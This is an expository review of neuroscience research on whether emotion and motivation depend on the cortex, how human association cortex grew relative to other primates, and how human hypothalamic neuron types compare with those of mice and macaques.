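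Parvizi, Veit and colleagues (2022), in *Complex negative emotions induced by electrical stimulation of the human hypothalamus*, studied a patient who had electrodes in many parts of the brain. Stimulating a point near the ventromedial hypothalamus made the patient feel profound shame, sadness and fear. The study used sham stimulation as a control, and the effect varied with the strength of the current. Stimulating this region in animals causes attack, but the patient reported no anger. This might be a difference between species, or it might equally reflect the electrode's exact position, since the region contains several kinds of neuron and only one person was studied.

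Shame is hard to explain here if, as Panksepp held, it is a tertiary emotion that depends on the cortex. Either it is more basic than he thought, or the current reached the cortex. The second explanation is plausible because single pulses at the same point set off responses in the prefrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex and insula, as well as in the amygdala and hippocampus.

Deep stimulation can also feel good. *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* describes two patients who felt euphoric when researchers stimulated the amygdala. One laughed, said he "could do this all day" and pictured places from his childhood. In other trials he imagined green pastures so vividly that he felt the mist and fresh air. Such detailed scenes very probably involved his cortex.

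Stimulating the cortex rarely has comparable effects. *Visceral and emotional responses to direct electrical stimulations of the cortex* found that the emotion patients reported was mainly fear, mostly when the amygdala or hippocampus was stimulated and seldom when the outer surface of the brain was. Panksepp took such results as evidence that the cortex doesn't generate feelings, because if it did, stimulating it should evoke them.

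Failure to evoke feelings by stimulating the cortex is weak evidence that emotion and motivation don't need it. *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness* (Coppola, 2023) cites an analysis of 1,537 cortical stimulations in 67 patients, in which stimulating the prefrontal or posterior medial cortex rarely changed their experience in any way. The prefrontal cortex is important for planning, yet stimulating it doesn't produce a plan. A simple current may be unable to imitate the activity that association cortex needs for planning or feeling. Coppola agrees that deep stimulation has the most extreme effects, but warns that any of these effects may come from changes in a wider network.

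### Why people and monkeys depend more on the cortex

A rat whose cortex has been removed can run, wrestle and find its way around, but children with hydranencephaly have severe motor disabilities. One reason is that the human cortex controls the brainstem and spinal cord more directly than the rat cortex does.

Primates also rely heavily on the cortex to see. Key and colleagues describe an experiment in which surgeons removed large areas of cortex from monkeys but left the visual cortex intact. The monkeys went blind immediately and began to recover some vision within months. When the surgeons also removed the lower part of the frontal cortex, the blindness was permanent. This matters for motivation because a monkey that can't see a snake or a piece of fruit won't react to the sight of it, even if its circuits for fear and hunger are undamaged.

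Merker acknowledges that adults who suffer massive damage to the cortex on both sides usually enter a persistent vegetative state. This is the hardest fact to explain for anyone who thinks the brainstem alone can support emotion. He explains that such damage also disrupts brainstem mechanisms that normally receive cortical input. Coppola adds that the reported cases of complete cortical destruction usually had metabolic or toxic causes, which could also have harmed deeper regions. Both explanations are plausible, but if Merker's is right, the adult human brainstem depends on the cortex in a way that a cat's apparently does not.

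More limited damage shows more clearly what the human cortex contributes. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper treated epilepsy by removing large pieces of cortex under local anaesthetic, and reported from 750 operations that patients stayed conscious during the removal. Yet damage to the frontal lobes on both sides can cause abulia, a loss of will in which a person hardly starts anything. Coppola describes an adult with such damage who seemed cut off from the surroundings but still followed commands. By contrast, an eight-year-old who had grown up almost without frontal lobes had trouble with attention and abstract thought, but relatively normal emotions, language and memory. The comparison rests on two people, but it suggests that motivation comes to depend on the frontal cortex when it is present, and that a brain that develops without it can partly compensate.

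Even in adults, some emotional expression bypasses the areas that control voluntary movement. According to *Affect before diagnosis*, a stroke in the cortex can leave people unable to smile on request, although they still smile when amused. After damage to certain deeper structures, people can smile on request but not when amused.

These findings support the fairly firm conclusion that circuits below the cortex can produce rage in cats and play in rats, and probably account for much of the smiling, crying and simple preference in children with hydranencephaly. But people depend on the cortex far more than rats do to notice what a drive is about and to keep acting on it.

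### Behaviour and feeling

In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (2019), the neuropsychologist Mark Solms argues that the brainstem generates consciousness and that the most basic form of consciousness is feeling. He points out that a very small lesion in the upper brainstem can cause a coma, while animals and children without a cortex remain awake and emotional.

Solms rejects the view that the brainstem keeps the cortex active and the cortex does the feeling, but that view also predicts the effect of brainstem lesions. Cutting the power to a television removes the picture, even though the power supply doesn't produce it. His argument therefore depends on the claim that decorticate animals and children feel something, and the evidence for that claim is their behaviour.

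Physiologists had a similar dispute about frogs in the nineteenth century. As Key and colleagues recount, Eduard Pflüger saw headless frogs move restlessly and tuck away a paw he had pulled, and he thought they felt discomfort. Friedrich Goltz, who was more cautious, held that an animal that doesn't respond to a stimulus probably doesn't feel it, but that one that does respond may or may not. Few people today would say a headless frog suffers, so behaviour that looks purposeful isn't enough to show feeling. Decorticate rats do much more than the frogs did, which makes feeling more plausible, but even their pursuit of rewarding stimulation doesn't prove it.

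Some patients can tell doctors that their expressions don't match their feelings. In pseudobulbar affect, damage to pathways between the cortex and the brainstem causes sudden fits of laughing or crying, and a patient may laugh uncontrollably while feeling angry. *Affect before diagnosis* treats the condition as evidence that emotion arises in deeper circuits, but the condition is better evidence that those circuits can produce the outward signs of an emotion without the feeling. Stimulating the subthalamic nucleus has also made some patients cry without feeling sad, though others who laughed said they were amused. A laughing child with hydranencephaly may therefore be amused or may be laughing without the feeling.

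Part of the disagreement is about what "conscious" means. Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, agrees with Merker that the midbrain is crucial for being awake, but thinks felt experience depends on the thalamus and cortex. *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007) argues that nothing these children or decorticate rats do seems to require reflection on their own thoughts. That is probably true, but it doesn't contradict Merker, who claims only that they have experiences of the simplest kind.

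*Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?*, a philosophy blog post, proposes a test that doesn't rely on emotional behaviour. People dream vividly during rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, so if children with hydranencephaly alternated between REM-like and other phases of sleep, that would be some evidence that they have experiences. But Solms found that patients with certain forebrain injuries stopped dreaming while their REM sleep stayed normal, and that others who had lost REM sleep still dreamed. REM sleep is therefore a poor sign of experience, especially in a child with a damaged forebrain.

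The patients who reported despair, shame or euphoria all had a working cortex, and the children who lack one can't talk. Until someone finds a sign of feeling that doesn't depend on speech, the evidence will fit both LeDoux's view that deep circuits trigger the cortex to produce feelings and the view of Panksepp's followers that the feelings arise before the cortex takes part.

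## How much human association cortex has grown, and by what process

People depend on the cortex more than rats do, and they have far more of it than even other primates. The human cortex has about three times the surface area of a chimpanzee's and ten times that of a macaque's. Researchers broadly agree on those figures but disagree about whether the association areas grew more than expected for a primate brain of human size, and whether natural selection favoured those areas in particular.

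### The cortex in humans, chimpanzees and macaques

Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates*, compared MRI scans of 60 people, 29 chimpanzees and 19 macaques. They modelled the surface of each cortex and measured the grey matter, which contains the cell bodies, and the white matter, the long fibres underneath. They focused mainly on the prefrontal cortex, the association cortex at the front of the brain.

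No groove marks the back edge of the prefrontal cortex, so the team relied on earlier microscope studies of brain tissue to locate it. Most prefrontal areas have a fourth layer of small, densely packed neurons, which fades out toward the motor areas behind them. Scans showing how much insulation surrounds nerve fibres helped to place the border in chimpanzees.

| | Human | Chimpanzee | Macaque |
|---|---|---|---|
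| Cortical surface | 1,843 cm² | 599 cm² | 193 cm² |
| Cortical grey matter | 512 cm³ | 134 cm³ | 34.4 cm³ |
| Prefrontal grey matter | 105 cm³ | 23.2 cm³ | 4.4 cm³ |
| Prefrontal share of grey matter | 21% | 17% | 13% |
| Primary visual cortex | 14.0 cm³ | 7.5 cm³ | 3.3 cm³ |
| Primary motor cortex | 11.2 cm³ | 8.1 cm³ | 1.4 cm³ |
| White matter | 443 cm³ | 119 cm³ | 21.8 cm³ |
| Prefrontal share of white matter | 12% | 7% | 5% |

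Human prefrontal grey matter has 4.5 times the volume of a chimpanzee's, and the rest of the cortex has 3.7 times the volume. The primary visual cortex is less than twice as large, and the primary motor cortex is 1.4 times as large. The white matter beneath the prefrontal cortex differs most, at about six times the chimpanzee volume.

Donahue and colleagues also tried a broader definition of prefrontal cortex, which adds frontal areas that lack a clear fourth layer but are active when people think. By that definition, prefrontal cortex makes up 26% of grey matter in humans and 14% in macaques. They could not apply this definition to chimpanzees because nobody had the necessary recordings of chimpanzee brain activity.

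"The rest of the cortex" includes the association areas of the parietal and temporal lobes, which have also grown a great deal. Earlier studies stretched a map of the macaque cortex to fit a human one and found that some association regions had expanded twentyfold or more, but some early sensory areas only twofold. The largest figures are uncertain because researchers had to guess which human areas correspond to which macaque areas, and the computer could have stretched some parts of the map too much.

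### Counting neurons

In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), the Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that all this is what we should expect of a large primate. She helped develop a way to count the cells in a whole brain. A researcher dissolves a brain region into a uniform suspension, counts the cells in small samples and uses those counts to estimate the total.

She used these counts to work out how brain size rises with the number of neurons in different groups of mammals. Rodent neurons get bigger as they become more numerous, so a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as large. Primate neurons stay about the same size, so ten times as many neurons make a brain only 11 times as large. A rodent brain as heavy as a person's would therefore have about 12 billion neurons. The primate rule, which she calculated without human data, predicts 93 billion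 for a brain of that weight, and human brains turned out to have about 86 billion.

The prediction is less accurate for the cortex alone. A primate brain of human size should have 25 billion cortical neurons, but the human cortex has 16 billion, more than a third fewer. The prediction for the whole brain is nearly right because the cerebellum contains four-fifths of the brain's neurons and has about as many as predicted, or slightly more. According to the review *Length of the Neurogenic Period*, other counting methods have put the human cortex at 21 to 26 billion neurons. That range would fit the prediction, but the count of 16 billion is the fairer test because it was made by dissolving tissue, as were the counts behind the rule. Neither estimate gives the human cortex substantially more neurons than expected for a primate brain of its size.

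Herculano-Houzel also found that the cortex makes up 82% of the human brain's mass but has only 19% of its neurons, a share similar to that in many other mammals. The cortex has still outgrown the drive circuits. Its share stays level because the cerebellum gains neurons just as quickly, and in larger brains both outgrow everything else, including the hypothalamus, brainstem and striatum, which together have only about one billion of the 86 billion human neurons.

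Gabi, Neves and colleagues (2016), in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, applied the same counting method to the prefrontal cortex. They cut one hemisphere from each of eight primate species into two-millimetre slices and counted the neurons in each slice. The prefrontal region contained about 8% of the cortex's neurons in both humans and other primates. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* gives a similar share for the frontal association areas of a mouse.

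Barton and Venditti (2013), in *Human frontal lobes are not relatively large*, reached a similar conclusion from sizes instead of neuron counts. They analysed five sets of measurements with statistical methods that account for similarities between related species. Human frontal lobes, and particular regions within them, were as large as the sizes of other brain structures would predict. The relative size of the frontal cortex also changed at an unremarkable rate on the branch of the family tree that leads to humans, and faster on some other branches. Barton and Venditti accept that the human frontal lobes grew quickly and take up a larger share of the brain, but argue that other areas grew along with them.

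### How similar data give opposite answers

In 2017, a year before Donahue's group published its measurements, Smaers, Gómez-Robles and colleagues concluded in *Exceptional Evolutionary Expansion of Prefrontal Cortex in Great Apes and Humans* that the prefrontal cortex of humans and other great apes had grown well beyond what scaling predicts. This flatly contradicts Barton and Venditti's conclusion. The two can differ so much because the answer depends on where researchers draw the boundary of the prefrontal cortex, what they measure inside it and what they compare it with.

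Gabi's group defined the prefrontal cortex as everything in front of the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. This boundary is easy to find in any brain. Schoenemann, Sheehan and Glotzer (2005) had also used it, in *Prefrontal white matter volume is disproportionately larger in humans*, and expected it to miss some of the human prefrontal cortex. Donahue and colleagues confirmed this, finding that it includes about 80% of a chimpanzee's prefrontal grey matter but only 74% of a person's. When they used this boundary, the prefrontal share fell from 21% to 15% in humans and from 17% to 14% in chimpanzees, so most of the difference disappeared.

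But the choice of boundary doesn't fully explain why estimates differ. Using the same boundary, Donahue's group found that 15% of human grey matter was prefrontal, while Gabi's group found 10%. Gabi's figure came from a single human brain, so Donahue's is probably the better estimate.

The estimate of growth also depends on whether it is based on volume or on the number of neurons. In Gabi's data, the prefrontal region had 10% of the grey matter in humans and 7.6% in macaques, a difference of about a third. Its share of cortical neurons was nearly the same, at 8% in humans and 7.35% in macaques. These results can both be true because neurons are more thinly spread in the human prefrontal cortex. Semendeferi (2011), in *Spatial organization of neurons*, found more space between columns of neurons at the very front of the brain in humans than in apes, which leaves more room for connections.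 A neuron count doesn't capture this extra room, or differences between the neurons themselves. In monkeys, for example, the main excitatory neurons of the prefrontal cortex have more branches and more contact points than those in early visual areas. Volume includes the wiring, but it can't show whether a larger region has more neurons or more wiring.

Estimates of how much the human prefrontal cortex has grown depend most on the baseline used. Smaers and colleagues argue that the prefrontal cortex works on information that other areas have already processed, so researchers should compare it with those areas, such as the primary visual cortex. Barton and colleagues reply that the human visual cortex is unusually small, which would make any area look large by comparison.

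Donahue's figures can show how much the result depends on the choice of baseline. For each baseline, the table gives the exponent at which prefrontal cortex scales with it from macaques to chimpanzees, and the human value that exponent predicts.

| | Rest of cortex as baseline | Primary visual cortex as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, chimpanzee relative to macaque | 3.7 times | 2.3 times |
| Prefrontal cortex, chimpanzee relative to macaque | 5.3 times | 5.3 times |
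| Exponent | about 1.3 | about 2.0 |
| Baseline, human relative to chimpanzee | 3.7 times | 1.9 times |
| Predicted human prefrontal cortex | about 120 cm³ | about 80 cm³ |
| Measured human prefrontal cortex | 105 cm³ | 105 cm³ |

Humans have slightly less prefrontal cortex than predicted when the baseline is the rest of the cortex, but about a quarter more when the baseline is the visual cortex. Neither prediction is very reliable, because two species are far too few to establish a scaling rule and a small error in the macaque figures would change both results. But the example shows how two careful teams could draw opposite conclusions from the same brains.

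Smaers and colleagues used many more species, in two data sets of 13 and 19. When they compared the prefrontal cortex with the rest of the cortex, the larger set gave only borderline evidence that human and great ape grey matter was unusual (p = 0.061). The smaller set gave a much clearer result (p = 0.007), but it consists of measurements that the German anatomist Korbinian Brodmann published in 1909. *The prefrontal cortex* reports Brodmann's estimates that prefrontal cortex covers up to 29% of the human cortex, 17% of a chimpanzee's and 11.5% of a rhesus macaque's. His chimpanzee and macaque shares are close to Donahue's, but his human share is higher than either of theirs.

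Fossils haven't settled how much human association cortex has grown, or by what process. Brains don't fossilise, though the inside of a skull preserves their size and some of their surface pattern. The main growth began about 2 to 2.5 million years ago, with the first members of the genus *Homo*, according to Amano, Tanabe and Ogihara (2025), in *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network*. Earlier human relatives had brains about as large as a chimpanzee's. Many scientists have claimed fossil evidence for special changes in the frontal lobes, but there is none so far, according to Bruner (2017), in *Language, Paleoneurology, and the Fronto-Parietal System*. The folds of the frontal lobe have had a similar pattern in all human species for at least two million years.

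DeCasien and colleagues expect the dispute to continue until researchers agree on criteria and measure more species. But much of it concerns the prefrontal cortex alone, and the evidence on association cortex as a whole is more consistent. The review *A Brain for Speech* concludes that prefrontal cortex grew together with the parietal and temporal association areas, while the sensory and motor areas changed less. That would explain why prefrontal cortex looks very large compared with visual cortex but ordinary in size compared with the rest of the cortex, most of which also grew. Smaers's group partly disagrees because it found that human prefrontal cortex had outgrown even the other association areas.

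### Coordinated growth

Finlay and Darlington (1995), in *Linked regularities in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, traced the tendency of larger primate brains to have proportionally more cortex to the order in which the parts of the brain form. In 131 species of primates, bats and insectivores, they found that total brain size predicts the sizes of most brain parts very well. The parts that grow most in larger brains are those whose neurons form last. This order is much the same across mammals, with the cortex near the end.

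A simplified example shows why late parts would grow most. Suppose the progenitor cells of an early part double ten times before they start making neurons, and those of a late part double twenty times. If evolution stretches the whole schedule by a tenth, the early part gets one extra doubling and the late part gets two, so the early part ends up twice as large and the late part four times as large. If the schedule stretches by another tenth, they reach four and sixteen times their original sizes. On logarithmic axes, these values fall on a straight line with a slope of 2. A single change in timing can therefore produce a scaling rule without any change specific to the late part.

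The change in timing need not be large. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* gives the length of pregnancy as 35 weeks in chimpanzees and 38 in humans. The human brain has about three times as many neurons as a gorilla's or an orangutan's, and tripling a population of cells takes fewer than two extra doublings.

On this account, the cortex's share of the brain could rise without selection for cognition in particular. Finlay and Darlington suggest that selection for almost any ability would most likely enlarge the whole brain except the parts that handle smell. If human ancestors with slightly larger brains were better at finding food, for example, their descendants would have inherited more cortex for planning and language, whether or not those abilities had been useful at first. DeCasien and colleagues report that recent studies of many primate species link brain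 size more closely to diet and other ecological factors than to social life. The drive circuits would have grown too, but by less, because many of their neurons form early in development.

Charvet (2017) applies the same reasoning inside the cortex. Upper-layer neurons form last, and many connect one part of the cortex with another. The deeper layers contain most of the neurons that send fibres out of the cortex. As development lengthens and brains expand, upper-layer neurons become disproportionately numerous. A larger cortex would therefore have relatively more neurons that exchange signals with other parts of the cortex and relatively fewer that send signals to structures such as the hypothalamus. The absolute number of outgoing fibres could still rise, so a larger cortex doesn't necessarily have less influence on the drive circuits.

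Coordinated growth can't explain everything in the measurements. Finlay and Darlington state the rule for major divisions of the brain, such as the cortex as a whole. It doesn't explain why the primary visual cortex makes up less than 3% of human cortical grey matter but nearly 6% of a chimpanzee's. The close fit between brain size and the sizes of parts also leaves room for large deviations. When the largest brain in a sample is thousands of times the size of the smallest, a part can be twice as large as the rule predicts and still lie close to the line.

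### Mosaic evolution

The biologists Robert Barton and Paul Harvey argued in 2000 that parts of the brain can also evolve separately, which they called mosaic evolution. In their view, natural selection acts on systems of connected parts that do a particular job. These parts evolve together, even if they lie far apart and form at different times, while other parts of the brain may stay the same.

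Nocturnal primates tend to have larger olfactory bulbs, which process smell, while diurnal ones tend to have larger visual areas. When primates switched to better diets or lived in bigger groups, the olfactory system expanded in nocturnal lineages and the visual system expanded in diurnal ones, a difference that uniform enlargement of the brain would not have produced.

Breeding experiments and genetic studies also show that brain parts can vary independently. Researchers bred guppies for the size of one brain region and changed that region within a few generations without changing the others. In people, largely different genes influence the size of the cortex and the size of the structures beneath it. DeCasien and colleagues conclude from such results that development constrains brain evolution only weakly. The human studies compare individuals, whose differences may not have the same causes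 as differences between species, but they suggest that natural selection could have enlarged one part without the other.

The two theories are hard to tell apart because mosaic evolution can also make parts grow together. If the cortex can't work well without a cerebellum to match, selection for a larger one will enlarge both. That is how DeCasien and colleagues explain why the two have evolved together across mammals. Finlay and Darlington would attribute the same pattern to shared developmental timing. Parts growing together therefore isn't evidence for either explanation, and distinguishing them requires a case in which one part changed and the other didn't.

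Both explanations are probably partly right. *Developmental structure in brain evolution* (Finlay, Darlington and Nicastro, 2001) reported that for nine of 11 brain structures, the tendency of the parts to vary together mattered more than body size or the group an animal belongs to. Studies of primates, fish and lizards also find that overall brain size explains most of the variation, and that much of the rest reflects how particular species live. The evidence is against a strict developmental rule that selection can't break, but coordinated growth is still the usual pattern.

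If the human cortex grew mainly through coordinated scaling, its size is weak evidence of which abilities natural selection favoured, and the drive circuits should have grown by a predictable but smaller amount. If it grew through mosaic evolution, selection presumably favoured something that the association areas do. The drive circuits could then have shrunk, grown or stayed the same size independently of the cortex, so researchers would have to measure them directly.

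### The tethering hypothesis

Neither theory explains why the extra cortex became association cortex with its own kind of wiring. Buckner and Krienen (2013) proposed an explanation, the tethering hypothesis, in *The evolution of distributed association networks in the human brain*.

In the embryo, chemical gradients across the developing cortex help determine what each patch will become. Signals from the senses then reach the primary areas and pass to neighbouring areas, which develop into a sequence of processing stages. In a small brain, nearly all of the cortex is close enough to these anchor points to be influenced by them. Buckner and Krienen suggest that as the cortex expanded, large regions between the anchor points ended up too far away to be constrained by them, and that these regions connected to one another and formed the networks that now span the human association cortex.

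Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's Randy Buckner and Fenna Krienen* reports Buckner's view that this organisation did not evolve specifically for social life, language or planning, but may have made those abilities possible. Finlay and Darlington showed how coordinated scaling could have expanded the cortex without selection for cognition. Buckner and Krienen go further, suggesting that the cortex's most distinctive wiring could also have arisen without such selection.

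The idea fits what is known about association areas, which lie between the sensory and motor areas, have long-distance connections and mature late. But Buckner and Krienen designed the hypothesis to explain those facts, so those facts don't count as a test of it. Bownds (2013), in *How our advanced capabilities may have come from separation*, quotes the two describing it as a speculation that awaits "further support or falsification". The association networks occupy roughly the same places in most people's brains, which suggests that something other than distance from the senses helps to arrange them.

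Human association cortex might also develop late because evolution changed the timetable of the prefrontal cortex in particular, which would favour mosaic evolution. Smaers and colleagues see a sign of this in evidence that the activity of genes involved in making synapses peaks in the human prefrontal cortex about five years after birth, compared with a few months in chimpanzees and macaques. Chimpanzees also finish insulating their cortical fibres by sexual maturity, while people continue into their twenties. However, a longer childhood gives every part of the cortex longer to form connections.

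### Changes in connections and layout

Even if the human cortex were only as large as scaling predicts, it might work differently because of how its areas connect. *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas* (Bryant, Camilleri and colleagues, 2025) compared these connections in 30 people, 23 chimpanzees and eight macaques using diffusion MRI, which infers the paths of nerve fibres from how water moves along them.

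Researchers first identified 18 large bundles of fibres that humans, chimpanzees and macaques all have. For each point on the cortex, they estimated how likely it was to connect to each bundle, which gave every point a profile of 18 numbers. For each point on the human cortex, they then searched the whole chimpanzee cortex for the point with the most similar profile. If even the best match was poor, that part of the human cortex had connections with no close equivalent in chimpanzees. They repeated the search in macaques. With this method, nobody needs to decide in advance which human area corresponds to which chimpanzee area.

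Human cortex matched chimpanzee cortex least well in the middle of the temporal lobe, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, and in parts of the frontal lobe. Much of the difference came from the arcuate fascicle, a curved bundle of fibres that links the temporal and frontal lobes and is important for language. In people it reaches well into the middle temporal lobe, but the best-matching temporal areas in chimpanzees and macaques had no such connection. In the lower frontal lobe, the best-matching area in chimpanzees had some of these fibres and the one in macaques had none. The bundle therefore seems to have extended first in the frontal lobe, in the ancestors of apes, and later in the temporal lobe, in the human line.

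Bryant and colleagues then searched a database of human brain-imaging studies and found that the distinctively human areas are most often active during language and social tasks. They argue that their results count against theories that explain what is special about people mainly by the prefrontal cortex.

Their data support the importance of the temporal and parietal lobes, but one of the most distinctive spots was in the upper frontal cortex, where people have strong connections to the parietal lobe that neither of the other species shares. This spot covers part of the premotor cortex, the area that controls eye movements, and the zone between these two areas and the prefrontal cortex. Donahue's group counted that zone as prefrontal only under its broader definition and excluded the eye-movement area entirely. Whether the spot is evidence for prefrontal change depends on where researchers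 draw the prefrontal boundary, the same issue that has divided them over prefrontal size.

Some of the differences may also come from the scans. The macaque brains were scanned after death in fine detail, while the chimpanzee scans came from an archive of living animals and were coarser than the human ones. The method follows only large bundles, so it would miss changes in the short connections within an area or in the thin fibres that link the cortex with the hypothalamus.

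An earlier comparison of 57 people and 20 chimpanzees, *Evolutionary expansion of connectivity between multimodal association areas in the human brain*, found much the same pattern. The connections that appeared in people but not in chimpanzees mostly linked association areas of the temporal, parietal and lower frontal lobes. Links between association areas were also more central to the human network, meaning that more of the shortest routes between other areas passed through them. The two studies used similar scanning methods, so they could share some errors, but both indicate that the human cortex differs from a chimpanzee's in wiring as well as size.

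*Expansion of a conserved architecture* (2025) reports a different pattern in the visual cortex, which it compares between humans and macaques using maps of the visual field. In each map, neighbouring patches of cortex respond to neighbouring points in the scene, so researchers can recognise the same map in both species. The human visual cortex is larger mainly because the maps that macaques also have take up more surface, and to a lesser extent because humans have more areas. The maps in the parietal lobe grew most. In other human studies, the areas that had expanded most were active during advanced tasks that involve more than seeing.

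That result is a problem for the simplest version of the tethering hypothesis. The parietal areas expanded greatly and took on new functions, yet they kept their orderly maps of the visual field, so growth alone didn't detach them from sensory input. Buckner and Krienen could reply that their hypothesis concerns the regions between the sensory systems, which may have no such maps. The study also found that the areas already had their adult proportions in newborn babies, so reading, tool use and other experience can't have caused the parietal maps' expansion, though experience may well determine what people use them for.

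## How far the human hypothalamus, striatum and amygdala have changed

Researchers know much less about how the deep structures of the brain changed in human evolution than about how the cortex changed. Detailed comparisons of the human hypothalamus are mostly with mice, but researchers have also compared the human striatum and amygdala with those of apes. Only the comparisons with apes can show what changed after the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

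How a change affects motivation depends on what the altered cells do. A change in the hypothalamus probably affects a drive or the body's internal balance. The striatum contributes to motivation, learning and movement, so a change there could affect any of them. Researchers can rarely tell which from tissue measurements.

### Matching human neurons with mouse neurons

The largest cell atlas of the human hypothalamus comes from Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues (2025), in *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus*. They measured gene activity in frozen tissue from eight donors and added published data from three more, for a total of 433,369 cells, about 166,000 of them neurons. They grouped the neurons computationally into 413 clusters and compared these with 320 clusters from their earlier mouse atlas.

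The comparison took four steps:

1. The team kept the 18,279 genes that have a clear counterpart in both species, and from these selected 1,404 whose activity varied a lot from cell to cell in both.
2. A neural network compressed each neuron's activity in the selected genes into a short list of numbers. Neurons with similar activity got similar lists, whichever species they came from.
3. The team averaged the lists within each cluster and calculated how closely every human cluster correlated with every mouse cluster.
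4. They reduced each correlation by the amount it fell short of that cluster's best one, and linked two clusters only if the result was above 0.7.

Suppose a human cluster has correlations of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.78 with three mouse clusters. Subtracting each correlation's gap from the best one lowers the second to 0.80 and the third to 0.66. The human cluster therefore matches the first two mouse clusters but not the third. If its best correlation had been 0.65, it would have had no match.

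By this method, 131 of the 413 human clusters (32%) had no match in mice, and 70 of the 320 mouse clusters (22%) had none in people. This is partly because the two atlases covered slightly different areas. But both sampled the middle of the hypothalamus well, including several cell groups that control eating, and 30 of the 91 human clusters there (33%) still had no match.

An unmatched cluster may be a new type of neuron, an old type whose gene activity has changed enough to fail the test, or a type so rare that the other atlas missed it. But the method favours matches, because it ignores genes that only one species has and because the team trained the network for longer than usual to bring the two species' neurons closer together. The percentage also depends on the threshold, so "a third" is best taken to mean that many neuron types differ noticeably but most remain recognisable.

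Several of the unmatched clusters come from the dorsomedial hypothalamus, where one group of neurons seems more varied in people than in mice. This region helps regulate feeding and body temperature, so the extra variety could affect a drive, but gene activity alone doesn't show what these neurons do.

The atlases also allow a rough test of Chen and Macosko's claim that the number of neuron types in the hypothalamus rises faster than the number of neurons. If the human hypothalamus has ten times as many neurons as the mouse's, which is probably an underestimate, the claim predicts that the mouse's 320 types would become more than 3,200 in humans. The actual figure is 413, which implies that the number of types scales as the number of neurons raised to the power of about 0.11. This is closer to what Chen and Macosko expect of the cortex.

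They could reply that the human atlas sampled fewer neurons from a much larger structure and so missed more rare types. Counts also depend heavily on how finely a computer splits the data. Yao and colleagues counted 1,404 clusters in the mouse hypothalamus and neighbouring parts of the amygdala, over four times as many as the mouse atlas used here. Still, an exponent of 1 would fit only if the human atlas had missed almost nine in ten types. The hypothalamus has gained or altered some types, but there is no sign yet that it gained them as fast as the theory requires.

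### Appetite neurons and the GLP-1 receptor

At the base of the hypothalamus, neurons that make pro-opiomelanocortin (POMC) curb eating, while those that make agouti-related peptide (AgRP) promote it. Both are part of a pathway that responds to leptin, a hormone released by fat tissue. Genetic damage to this pathway causes severe obesity in people, mice and many other vertebrates, so its basic role has hardly changed.

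Some of these neurons can detect different hormones in people than in mice. The gut releases the hormone GLP-1 after a meal, and the obesity drug semaglutide imitates it, probably acting in part through POMC neurons. In mice, leptin receptors and GLP-1 receptors are on separate populations of POMC neurons. In people, Tadross and colleagues found both receptors in the cluster of neurons where the POMC gene is most active. The human cluster that best matches the GLP-1-sensitive POMC neurons of mice instead has a receptor for another hormone, calcitonin.

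People and mice have recognisably the same POMC neurons, but GLP-1 acts on different ones in each species. Even so, drugs that activate the GLP-1 receptor reduce eating in both. One reason may be that GLP-1 also acts through other neurons. One such type, which reduces eating in mice, has receptors for both leptin and GLP-1 in both species.

The main POMC neurons of mice have a receptor called BRS3 that the corresponding human neurons seem to lack. Drugs that activate BRS3 suppress appetite in mice, and companies have tried them in people. AgRP neurons in both species have receptors for ghrelin, a hormone that stimulates hunger, but the gene for an angiotensin receptor is highly active only in the human neurons. Angiotensin helps control blood pressure and thirst, so this might be a new link between appetite and fluid balance, but gene activity alone can't show whether it affects how much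 people eat.

A mouse receptor that seems to be missing in people may be present at levels that single-cell sequencing can't detect. The method found almost no trace of one neuropeptide Y receptor in the human hypothalamus, yet the team detected it easily when measuring gene activity in slices of tissue. The finding that human POMC neurons have the GLP-1 receptor is more secure, because it depends on detecting the receptor.

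Human genetics confirms that these neurons still influence how much people weigh. Among 419,692 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, rare, damaging variants in the gene for POMC and in MC4R, a gene for one of the receptors that POMC's products act on, were associated with differences in body mass index. Up to 0.3% of people carry harmful mutations in MC4R. A larger cortex lets people plan meals and go on diets, but they still depend on the circuit that regulates appetite in mice.

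### Development and the bonding hormones

In a 2025 news release, the Chinese Academy of Sciences describes research on how the hypothalamus forms in human and mouse embryos. The researchers identified three signalling centres that help divide the early hypothalamus into regions in both species. They also found a set of genes that may guide young neurons toward their adult types in the same way in humans and mice.

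Despite these similarities, the researchers found one type of neuron only in the human tissue, and its function is still unknown. Human neurons also showed much higher activity of genes for ion channels, receptors and other molecules that adjust how neurons respond. This could change the strength of a drive without changing the circuit's layout. But it could equally compensate for the human brain being larger, and we can't tell from higher gene activity whether any particular drive became stronger or weaker.

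The adult hypothalamus also keeps its embryonic layout. *Spatial transcriptomics identifies the molecular and disease landscapes of adult human hypothalamus* (2026) reports that the genes marking out regions from front to back in the embryo still do so in adults. It also identifies corresponding regions in people and mice, but finds that types of neuron are more clearly separated in people. This adds to the evidence that the layout is old and that its details changed more recently.

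The hormones oxytocin and vasopressin influence attachment as well as birth and the body's water balance. Tadross and colleagues found a human cluster, probably of large vasopressin neurons, in which the oxytocin gene was active together with two other genes. In mice, these genes mark separate cells. If single human neurons release both hormones, the systems for bonding and water balance may be less distinct in people. But the result is an average over many cells, and an active gene doesn't always lead to much hormone, so it is too early to infer anything about human attachment.

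### Macaques, and the missing ape data

The review *From identity to function* (2025), by Littleton, Tadross and Yeo, describes an atlas of the macaque hypothalamus based on 465,632 cells from eight males. Many types of neuron, including those that make AgRP or vasopressin, were similar in macaques and mice, but others differed. For example, some neurons that make the stress signal CRF are inhibitory in mice, while macaques have excitatory ones.

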